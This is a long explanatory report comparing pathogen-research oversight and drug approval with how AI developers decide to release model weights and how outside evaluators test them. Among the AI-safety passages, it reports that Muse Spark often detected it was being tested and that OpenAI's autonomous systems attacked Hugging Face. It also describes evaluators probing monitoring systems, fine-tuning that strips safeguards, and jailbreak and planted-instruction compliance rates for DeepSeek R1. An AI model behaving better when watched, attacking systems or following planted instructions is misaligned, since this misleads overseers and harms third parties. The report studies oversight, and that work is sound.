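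Agencies were supposed to set up the board by mid-October and issue guidance to research institutions by mid-November. In November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still described the NIH guidance as pending and the flagged projects as paused. NIH is considering a separate draft policy that would extend its biosafety rules to all biohazards and strengthen the local committees.

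### Research without federal money

A funder has little power over a laboratory that doesn't need its money. In 2022 Boston University scientists combined parts of two strains of the virus that causes COVID-19. NIAID said the team had not mentioned the experiment in its grant applications. The university replied that it had paid for the work itself and had no duty to tell NIAID. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had both approved the experiment. The commission regulates high-security laboratories in Boston regardless of who funds them.

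The 2026 policy does only a little to close this gap. Institutions that take federal money for life-science research must identify dangerous experiments funded from other sources and report them to their main federal funder every year, but the funding ban doesn't stop those experiments. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures, though it warns that not doing so may hurt their chances of federal grants later. A government working group will consider further rules for private research.

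One federal program already covers private laboratories. Anyone who holds certain listed pathogens, such as Ebola virus or the 1918 influenza strain, must register and accept inspections, and the program can refuse permission for some experiments. But the list is hard to keep up to date during an outbreak. HHS officials told GAO that adding the COVID-19 virus would have burdened the facilities that were testing and treating patients. GAO has also recommended a single federal body to evaluate the combined risks of high-security laboratories, including private ones, but nobody had created it as of December 2025.

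### Proposals for an independent board

Some experts want to take oversight away from the funders. Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) proposed a separate authority for the life sciences in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*. A bill in Congress, the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. High-risk projects would need this board's approval to receive federal money, so it would have the veto that the White House's board lacks.

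Senator Rand Paul reported the bill to the full Senate in September 2025. It had not become law when GAO completed its audit in January 2026. Six months later, the White House ordered the funding agencies to set up the advisory board. The House version, published by Rep. Morgan Griffith's office, would let the independent board extend its control to new categories of research by majority vote. The board could then respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress, but scientists would find it harder to predict which projects need approval.

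Scientists already complain that the White House policy is unpredictable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long favored tighter oversight, said in a report carried by Huxiu that it could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that the policy bans such broad categories of research that it will weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Other infectious disease experts raised similar concerns about preparedness in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*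 (Martonicz, 2026).

These objections are mostly to how broad and vague the rules are, and clearer definitions could answer some of them without leaving the decision to funders. But a board whose only job is to prevent accidents might become too cautious, as critics say the FDA is. The bill also gives the board power only over federal money, so it would do nothing about privately funded work.

### Why AI developers have no equivalent

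Funder review falls between drug approval and self-assessment. Like a drug sponsor, a scientist has to persuade somebody else before going ahead, and can be refused because the evidence is weak. But the funder wants the research to succeed, and it can withhold only its own money, not prohibit the work.

An AI developer that trains models with its own revenue or investors' money has no public funder whose approval it needs. Its investors could make safety reviews a condition of their support, as NIH does, but unlike NIH they expect to profit from releases. Government departments could put similar conditions in their contracts for AI services, but a company could turn down the contract and release its model anyway. Some university researchers do have public funders, but public grants rarely cover the cost of training the most capable models.

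The new pathogen rules don't fill this gap even for AI used in biology. The U.S. Government policy permits federal funding for purely computational research, including the design of new pathogens, unless the research involves foreign countries, institutions or people that the government considers a security concern. The restrictions on dangerous experiments apply once a scientist plans to make the organism in a laboratory. If the developer has already published the design software, people with no federal grant can use it too.

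## How AI developers decide whether to publish model weights

AI developers usually decide whether to publish a model's weights by following a procedure they wrote themselves. The main document is a safety framework, a published policy stating which risks the company tests for and which results would block a release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that these policies became standard among large AI companies after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In most of them, the company promises to add safeguards, limit who can use the model, or not release it if it can do certain dangerous things.

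### From the tests to the decision

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company updated in April 2026, explains how staff assess whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. They first describe how an attack might happen, consulting outside experts where appropriate. In one scenario, a small group with little training completes laboratory work that would normally be too difficult for it. Staff then list the abilities the model would need in order to help, and usually test for them on a version without safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

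Meta assigns the model one of three risk levels based on the results. A model is "moderate or lower" if it could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios, and Meta may release it. A model that could is "high", and Meta may release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. A model is "critical" if releasing it would enable an otherwise impossible attack and Meta can't prevent this, or if just continuing to develop it could be dangerous. Staff also test the safeguards and judge the remaining risk. An executive then approves the release or asks for more tests or better safeguards.

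These rules leave more to judgement than the FDA's. A drug company must specify its main analysis before the trial and then meet a numerical threshold. Meta doesn't give a figure for a "substantial" contribution and has no fixed set of tests, because the science is young and models keep changing. That is understandable, but a company that chooses its tests after seeing what a model can do may choose lenient ones without meaning to.

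At Meta, the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has final approval over releases and supervises the director of alignment and risk. He also leads the company's effort to catch up with its rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, recruited him from the data company Scale AI in 2025 in a deal valued at $14 billion, according to Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the framework doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to overrule a release. Employees will be able to report suspected violations of the policy confidentially to an internal governance team, the director and Wang.

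When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its policy left the decision to the chief executive or someone he designated. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff advised him. The board, which appoints the chief executive, could reverse his decision. Most board members did not work for OpenAI, but no government agency or other outside body had a vote.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

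OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* reports that the larger model, as released, did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. Because a determined misuser would modify an open-weight model first, OpenAI also did worst-case testing, which measures what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further for harmful tasks.

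In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to the web, and separately on hacking puzzles that require breaking into a practice system. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a leading closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High capability level. Compared with other companies' open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

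Some of the gaps were small. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

OpenAI therefore argued that even the most dangerous version its staff could make was below the company's own danger threshold. It also argued that the marginal risk was low, because anyone who wanted this kind of help could already get nearly as much from R1 or Kimi K2. The small gaps between the models support the second argument but weaken the first. If gpt-oss was almost as capable as o3, the first argument depended on how far o3 was below the threshold, and OpenAI had both set the threshold and judged o3 to be below it. The test also measured only what OpenAI's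 staff could get out of the model in 2025, and other people can apply better methods to the same weights years later.

OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results but not to repeat the test. Few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise to repeat it, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Over several weeks, the assessors saw records of test runs and details of the harmful training, and recommended improvements. OpenAI changed its final training process as a result. It also recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it declined the others.

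The gpt-oss review probably improved the test, but it was a weaker check than the FDA's review, in which statisticians can rerun a sponsor's analysis. The gpt-oss reviewers could point out gaps in the evidence but depended on OpenAI to fill them.

### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta had published the weights of its earlier models, but it did not publish those of Muse Spark, which it launched on April 8, 2026. At first Meta used the model mainly to run its own assistant, and Fortune (2026) noted that this made it even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to release later versions openly.

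Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* shows why publishing the model's weights in April would have been hard to defend. Some of Meta's tests covered steps that would normally stop an attacker, such as acquiring or producing a dangerous substance. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-source models.

| Tests of obstacles to an attack (scores out of 100) | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
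|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Muse Spark was far ahead of two of the models and roughly level with the third. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would substantially help an attacker, so it rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards. Meta counted its own uncertainty against the model, much as missing evidence counts against a drug under the 1962 law. But Meta had set this rule for itself and could change it.

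Meta then added safeguards and judged that they reduced the risk to moderate. The assistant refused dangerous questions, and Meta set up systems to deter people who kept asking and to look for suspicious patterns over time. These systems matter because refusals are never perfect. In one test, the assistant refused 98 percent of biological questions. If each question had an independent 2 percent chance of getting through, someone who asked 50 would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Meta can block such a person on its own service, but not if they have a private copy of the model.

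Meta did not test what Muse Spark could do after harmful further training, because users had no access to the weights. That was reasonable for a model on Meta's own servers, but the April assessment therefore could not support publishing the weights.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark detected that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. This is another weakness of the tests, because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. Meta found signs of this in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision.

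### What changed by October

On August 10 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's shares rose by as much as 2.6 percent that day, according to 鲍's Chinese report, *Meta开源最强AI模型，扎克伯格向OpenAI和Anthropic发起挑战*. In September Meta still planned to open version 1.2 but had not decided whether to open the newer 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Meta released the weights on October 15 as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2.

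Zuckerberg promised the release two months before Meta announced that the open version had met its safety thresholds. Meta may have done much of the testing by August, but Wang would have found it awkward to refuse a release that the chief executive had already announced to investors.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) only briefly describes the safety case. Meta gave the model extra safety training because open weights carry particular risks, and the model met the thresholds of a policy now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The company put detailed results in a model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Seven weeks later, in early December, the report did not seem to have appeared.

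Meta had published full reports on closed versions, including the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* and the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026). In its April framework, Meta had also promised to update a report promptly if a closed model became open. But outsiders were still waiting for the full evidence on the open version, which Meta can't withdraw.

The October announcement doesn't explain why Meta could publish the weights then but not in April. The differences included the extra safety training and Meta's use of a newer policy.

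Competing open-weight models had also improved. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Meta tested K3 when it published Muse Glimmer, a much smaller open-weight model, in August. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Unsloth's copy of Meta's model card, gives K3's scores on six tests of biological and chemical knowledge that the April report had also used. K3 scored higher than the original Muse Spark on three and lower on the other three. By the summer, anyone could download a model with about as much of this knowledge as the one Meta had withheld. But Muse Spark 1.2 was newer than the version compared with K3, and the card doesn't report how K3 scored on tests of the obstacles that stop real attackers.

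Meta used a marginal-risk argument for Glimmer, which it thought unlikely to enable new threats because the model was less capable than larger open-weight models. But the April framework defined the catastrophes it covered by comparison with what people could already do without general-purpose AI, so a competitor's new model would not make Muse Spark any safer by that measure. If Kimi K3 influenced the October decision, Meta was relying on Moonshot's release much as OpenAI had relied on releases by DeepSeek and Moonshot a year earlier.

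### Which safeguards survive publication

In the guide Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues consider which of the usual safeguards still work after the developer has published the weights.

| Safeguard | What happens after publication |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | It keeps working, because the model never learned the material |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | It keeps working until someone trains the model to stop refusing |
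| Filtering questions and answers | It works only where the company hosting the model chooses to do it |
| Watching for misuse and blocking accounts | It works on hosted services but not on private copies |
| Correcting faults | It works only for users who install the new version |

Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences available. In recent studies, models trained this way resisted harmful further training much better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training, and they did just as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply dangerous information that the model never learned, and researchers don't yet know exactly which training material produces which abilities.

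A developer also has to filter the data before it trains the model. Meta said it had filtered the data for the original Muse Spark, and some of that protection may carry over to the open version. But the extra safety training it announced in October is a less durable safeguard than data filtering.

A developer that expects to publish a model's weights should make that decision before training the model. If it decides afterwards, as Meta appears to have done with Muse Spark, it can add only weaker safeguards.

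### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.AI faced a more immediate danger with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, because it had trained the model to find security flaws in software. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It came third behind those two on a test of exploiting such flaws.

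Z.AI delayed publication of the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled settings. The company argued that defenders needed an open model too, and it had some evidence. It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, had also used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the leading American models refused to help.

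A short delay can help if the partners find a problem, if Z.AI improves the safeguards, or if software makers repair the flaws the model has found. Two weeks is not long for any of this, and many organisations take longer than that to install an available repair. Z.AI also announced the length of the delay before it finished testing, which suggests it expected to go ahead. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations, but in their account of the release they don't give the results or say what would have stopped it.

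### Green, yellow and red zones

The guide by Tse and colleagues gives developers a more explicit way to decide, by sorting models into green, yellow and red zones. A model is green, and ready for full publication, only if the risk is acceptable even for versions modified to cause harm. It is yellow if the risk is tolerable with further precautions, such as limiting access to approved researchers or keeping the model on the developer's servers while testing continues. It is red if it crosses a "red line", for example by giving serious help with biological or cyber attacks.

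To place a model, the developer considers where people will run it, who might misuse it, the worst it could do and how well society could withstand the harm. The limits should be stricter for open-weight models, because a dangerous ability a company could control on its own servers may be unacceptable in a published model. The guide also recommends the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed ones, as GLM-5.3 arguably was on CyberGym.

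The guide has no formula for combining the four considerations and leaves room for developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. That flexibility makes the guide easier to adopt but does not address the unilateralist's curse.

The yellow zone is useful for closed models but can only be temporary for a model whose developer intends to publish its weights. Restricted access ends on the day of publication, so by then the developer needs to show that the model belongs in the green zone, not merely that it has passed through several stages. For GLM-5.3, this means showing that a version without safeguards would not give attackers too much help. Two weeks of controlled use by trusted partners could provide some evidence, but only if the partners tested such a version.

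### How many developers do this testing

OpenAI, Meta and Z.AI are unusual in having each published at least part of their reasoning. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They proposed four criteria for testing such models in proportion to their particular risks, which methods designed for closed models tend to miss. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

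The review suggests that the careful worst-case testing of gpt-oss was far from normal. It doesn't show that 36 model families are dangerous, because many open-weight models are too weak to need elaborate tests, and a company may run tests that it never publishes. The review also ended before the releases of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open.

Outsiders know much less about how Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba decide. Their models strongly affect other developers' decisions because they are often the baseline for marginal risk. If Moonshot publishes a dangerous model after little testing, a more careful company can point to that model to justify its own release. Amazon's approach is closer to those of Meta and OpenAI. In 2025 it published a policy promising not to deploy a model that crosses its danger thresholds unless the model has appropriate safeguards, and it judges for itself whether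 a model has crossed them.

### Why companies publish or withhold weights

Developers consider commercial interests as well as safety tests. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta returned to open weights in August to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and to reassure investors. Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion that year, much of it on AI. An analyst quoted by 鲍 saw a gap in the market, because most of Meta's American rivals sold closed models while many developers wanted open ones.

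Chinese companies had been filling that gap. Lambert writes that without the new models from Meta and the American startup Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one in October. Lambert also writes that Reflection and the French company Mistral had announced their models' scores that week, but Meta published the weights of a stronger model before either of them had published its own. A company that had spent another month on tests would have lost some of the attention.

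Publishing weights can bring other benefits. Outside programmers improve the model and build products around it, and other companies pay to run it. Meta's licence lets many developers use Muse Spark Open for free but keeps some commercial restrictions. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang expects Chinese developers to use the model and welcomes this.

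Kitson also suggests that Meta wanted to benefit from a European exemption from some documentation duties. That was probably a minor motive at most. The Next Web points out that the exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk or whose licences contain certain commercial restrictions.

The main commercial reason to withhold weights is that competitors can copy, study and sell access to a published model without paying for its training. Wang told Bloomberg that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson. Meta kept Muse Wonder closed, a stronger model that it launched shortly before Muse Spark Open. It is hard to tell how much of this caution is about safety, since a company that wanted only to protect its lead would also withhold its best model and publish an older one.

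Meta also makes a political argument for openness. *The Future is for Everyone* calls for distributing superintelligence widely instead of centralising it, and Zuckerberg has criticised the idea that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe. He has also suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The argument is serious because a few companies with exclusive control of very capable AI could abuse it. But it applies most strongly to the best models, which Meta is withholding.

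### The developers' case for deciding themselves

Developers can reasonably argue that they know their models best, because they have the training records, the computing power and the people who built the safeguards. OpenAI's reviewers, for example, could not easily have repeated its worst-case test. Drug companies also know their products best, but they still have to give their evidence to the FDA and accept its decision.

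Developers' knowledge is also incomplete, because a release decision depends on the attackers as well as the model. Zhang finds that developers' tests often rest on unstated or inconsistent assumptions about attackers. A model might give little help to a trained virologist but a great deal to a beginner, so a test result is hard to interpret unless it is clear which kind of attacker the test represents. Intelligence agencies and biosecurity experts may know more about attackers than an AI company does. Zhang also cites the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament that current tests can show a model is dangerous but cannot show it is safe.

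Speed is a better argument for letting developers decide. Meta went from the first Muse Spark to version 1.3 in about five months. If every model had to wait ten months for a decision, as most drugs may under the FDA's current deadline, a newer one would replace it before anyone could use it. Researchers and defenders would also lose months of access. The case for speed is weaker for published weights than for hosted models, because the files remain available long after a newer model has replaced them, and a hurried decision can do harm for years.

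Developers also have reputations to protect. A company whose model helped someone cause a disaster could lose customers, staff and political support, and this risk probably explains much of companies' voluntary testing. The incentive is weaker for small companies, which have less to lose, and for open-weight models, because developers can't see who uses the weights or trace misuse back to a particular copy. It is usually easy to establish that a patient was taking the drug rofecoxib, but if someone plans an attack with a modified model on a private computer, investigators may never learn which company trained it.

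## What outside evaluators of AI models can see, publish and stop

Several leading AI developers now let outsiders test their models, and two have agreed to let them work inside the company. This testing is AI's closest equivalent to the FDA's review of a drug. But the FDA can refuse an application that lacks required data, whereas an evaluator of an AI model sees only what the developer agrees to show.

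### Access to the model, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

Some evaluators get no access to a model before its release. Those who get early access usually get "black-box" access, which lets them send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. With "grey-box" access, they can also see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and can train it further on their own data. "White-box" access lets them inspect and change everything inside the model.

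Black-box testing can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who asks the question 500 times has only a 39 percent chance of seeing that answer. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities could calculate directly how likely the answer is. Further training can also reveal abilities that the model's refusals hide, as in OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss.

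A developer can share information with outside evaluators about its training data, the finished product's tools and settings, its own test results and its safeguards. It might only answer yes or no to their questions. OpenAI, for example, once assured the nonprofit evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. At most, a developer hands over full reports and transcripts of its tests, which can show whether a model scored low because it lacks an ability or because the staff tested it badly.

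The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In less than a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but they can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. A longer evaluation may delay the release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so the version it releases is not the one they tested. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that a developer could also swap versions deliberately, and they suggest giving each version an identifying code.

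Even with generous access to a finished model, outside evaluators are too late to catch some dangers. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company and have the same access as its employees.

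### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access in September 2026, comparing it to that of the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

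Anthropic chose METR but does not pay it. METR is funded by donations, and the companies it studies give it only access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove sensitive information.

These redactions can be extensive. In November METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff had held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most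 informative. Anthropic said this material could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the removed material, so readers at least know how much they cannot check for themselves.

The public still learned something new through access to confidential documents. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report was less certain. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the difference in tone from the public version alone.

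In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and judged the evidence inadequate. The argument relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crude to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had reported the model automating a key field since its release. It expected Anthropic to correct the report. The model was already on sale, and METR could not have stopped its release even if it had disagreed about the risk.

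*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), posted a month before the October announcement, answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the independence standards required of accountants, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This is the main weakness in Amodei's comparison, since a bank cannot revoke its supervisors' authority. The social ties are a smaller problem, because METR has published unwelcome findings despite them.

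### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, describes more limited agreements.

Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. Transluce, a nonprofit, has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks like contract work.

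OpenAI chose all four. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. In 2025, OpenAI said that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they found, and that some declined.

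The publication terms have improved. In 2025, OpenAI's contracts required assessors to get its written approval before publishing. Now the assessors write their own reports, and OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before the public learns of them. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

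Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected most to the limits on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Employees can tell an evaluator which tests their colleagues distrust, and a database may not show this. OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees the company has not approved in advance.

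None of the four can block a release. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't warn the public about a danger it found in one. However, its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has the authority to delay a release and could do so in response to a bad finding.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

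Auditors in other industries have long depended on the companies they check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a 2013 paper by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment that tested the effects of changing this arrangement.

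The experiment covered 473 factories, about half of which kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the factories, in what the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent did. Many auditors wrote down a figure just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much pollution varies between factories), and the dirtiest factories cut theirs the most.

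The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It does show that requiring a company to hire an outside auditor can achieve very little if the company controls the auditor's income.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | A lottery | Anthropic | OpenAI |
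| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | METR's donors; Anthropic provides free use of its models | Varies; Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Who repeats the measurements | Hardly anyone | Other technicians, at some factories | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely |
| Who can act on a bad result | The state regulator | The state regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI and its board |

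METR and Transluce don't rely on developers for income, so they have less reason than Gujarat's old auditors to please the companies whose work they check. But they depend on developers for access to models. An evaluator that published too many embarrassing findings might not be invited back, and its donors might lose interest if it could no longer examine the most advanced models.

Random assignment would weaken this dependence, because a developer could no longer choose a friendly evaluator or drop a hostile one. Such assignment would be difficult today, since few organisations have the necessary skills and each specialises in different risks. A central pool would be easier to create, for example by charging every large developer a fee. Back-checks are feasible for tests that a second team can run on the same version of a model. They would be less useful for broad judgements about risk,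 on which two competent teams could disagree. Factories also cleaned up because a regulator could punish them, and better evaluators could not create that threat for AI developers.

### Proposals for audits and the companies' objections

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, and his co-authors proposed a more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. Auditors would use confidential information to check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet accepted standards. They would examine the company as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance, from the first, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to the fourth, continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. It recommends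 the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

A company's announcement can now describe both a week of black-box testing and a deep investigation as "external testing". This proposal would let readers tell them apart. But auditors only give an opinion, so for a failed audit to have consequences, a customer, insurer, investor or government would have to refuse to deal with the company.

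Developers object that auditors might leak trade secrets, and they have good reason to worry. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better model designs halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival that learned such a design could save a great deal of money. Some reasons for secrecy deserve less sympathy, such as hiding training data to avoid copyright claims. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting evaluators work on the company's premises or through an interface that never gives them the weights. Drug companies already give the FDA their formulas and manufacturing methods. An evaluator who works for several developers could still unintentionally carry ideas from one to another, which is one reason for the cooling-off periods in OpenAI's rules.

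Evaluators can also be a security risk. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held a copy of an unreleased model would attract attackers, so working at the developer's site is safer. Secure access seems possible. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

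The third objection is that developers must assign staff to set up access, supervise evaluators and answer their questions, and may have to postpone a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms and having one employee handle communication. The money involved is small. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, about 0.05% of the $145 billion that Meta alone planned to spend in 2026. Delay is probably the bigger problem, since a four-week evaluation is long for a company that releases a new model every two months.

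Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh its drawbacks because companies already invite evaluators voluntarily. This is weak evidence, since it shows only that companies value the limited access they have chosen to give. Evaluators' findings are more persuasive. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also revealed new ones.

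### Testing weights after publication

Publishing a model's weights greatly reduces the developer's advantage over outside testers. Anyone with enough computing power gets white-box access for as long as they like and can publish what they find, without a confidentiality agreement. The developer still knows more about the training data and its own tests, but an independent researcher can examine an open-weight model more deeply than most invited evaluators can examine a closed one.

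The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's models without needing the company's permission. In September 2025 it reported that when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Software agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they encountered.

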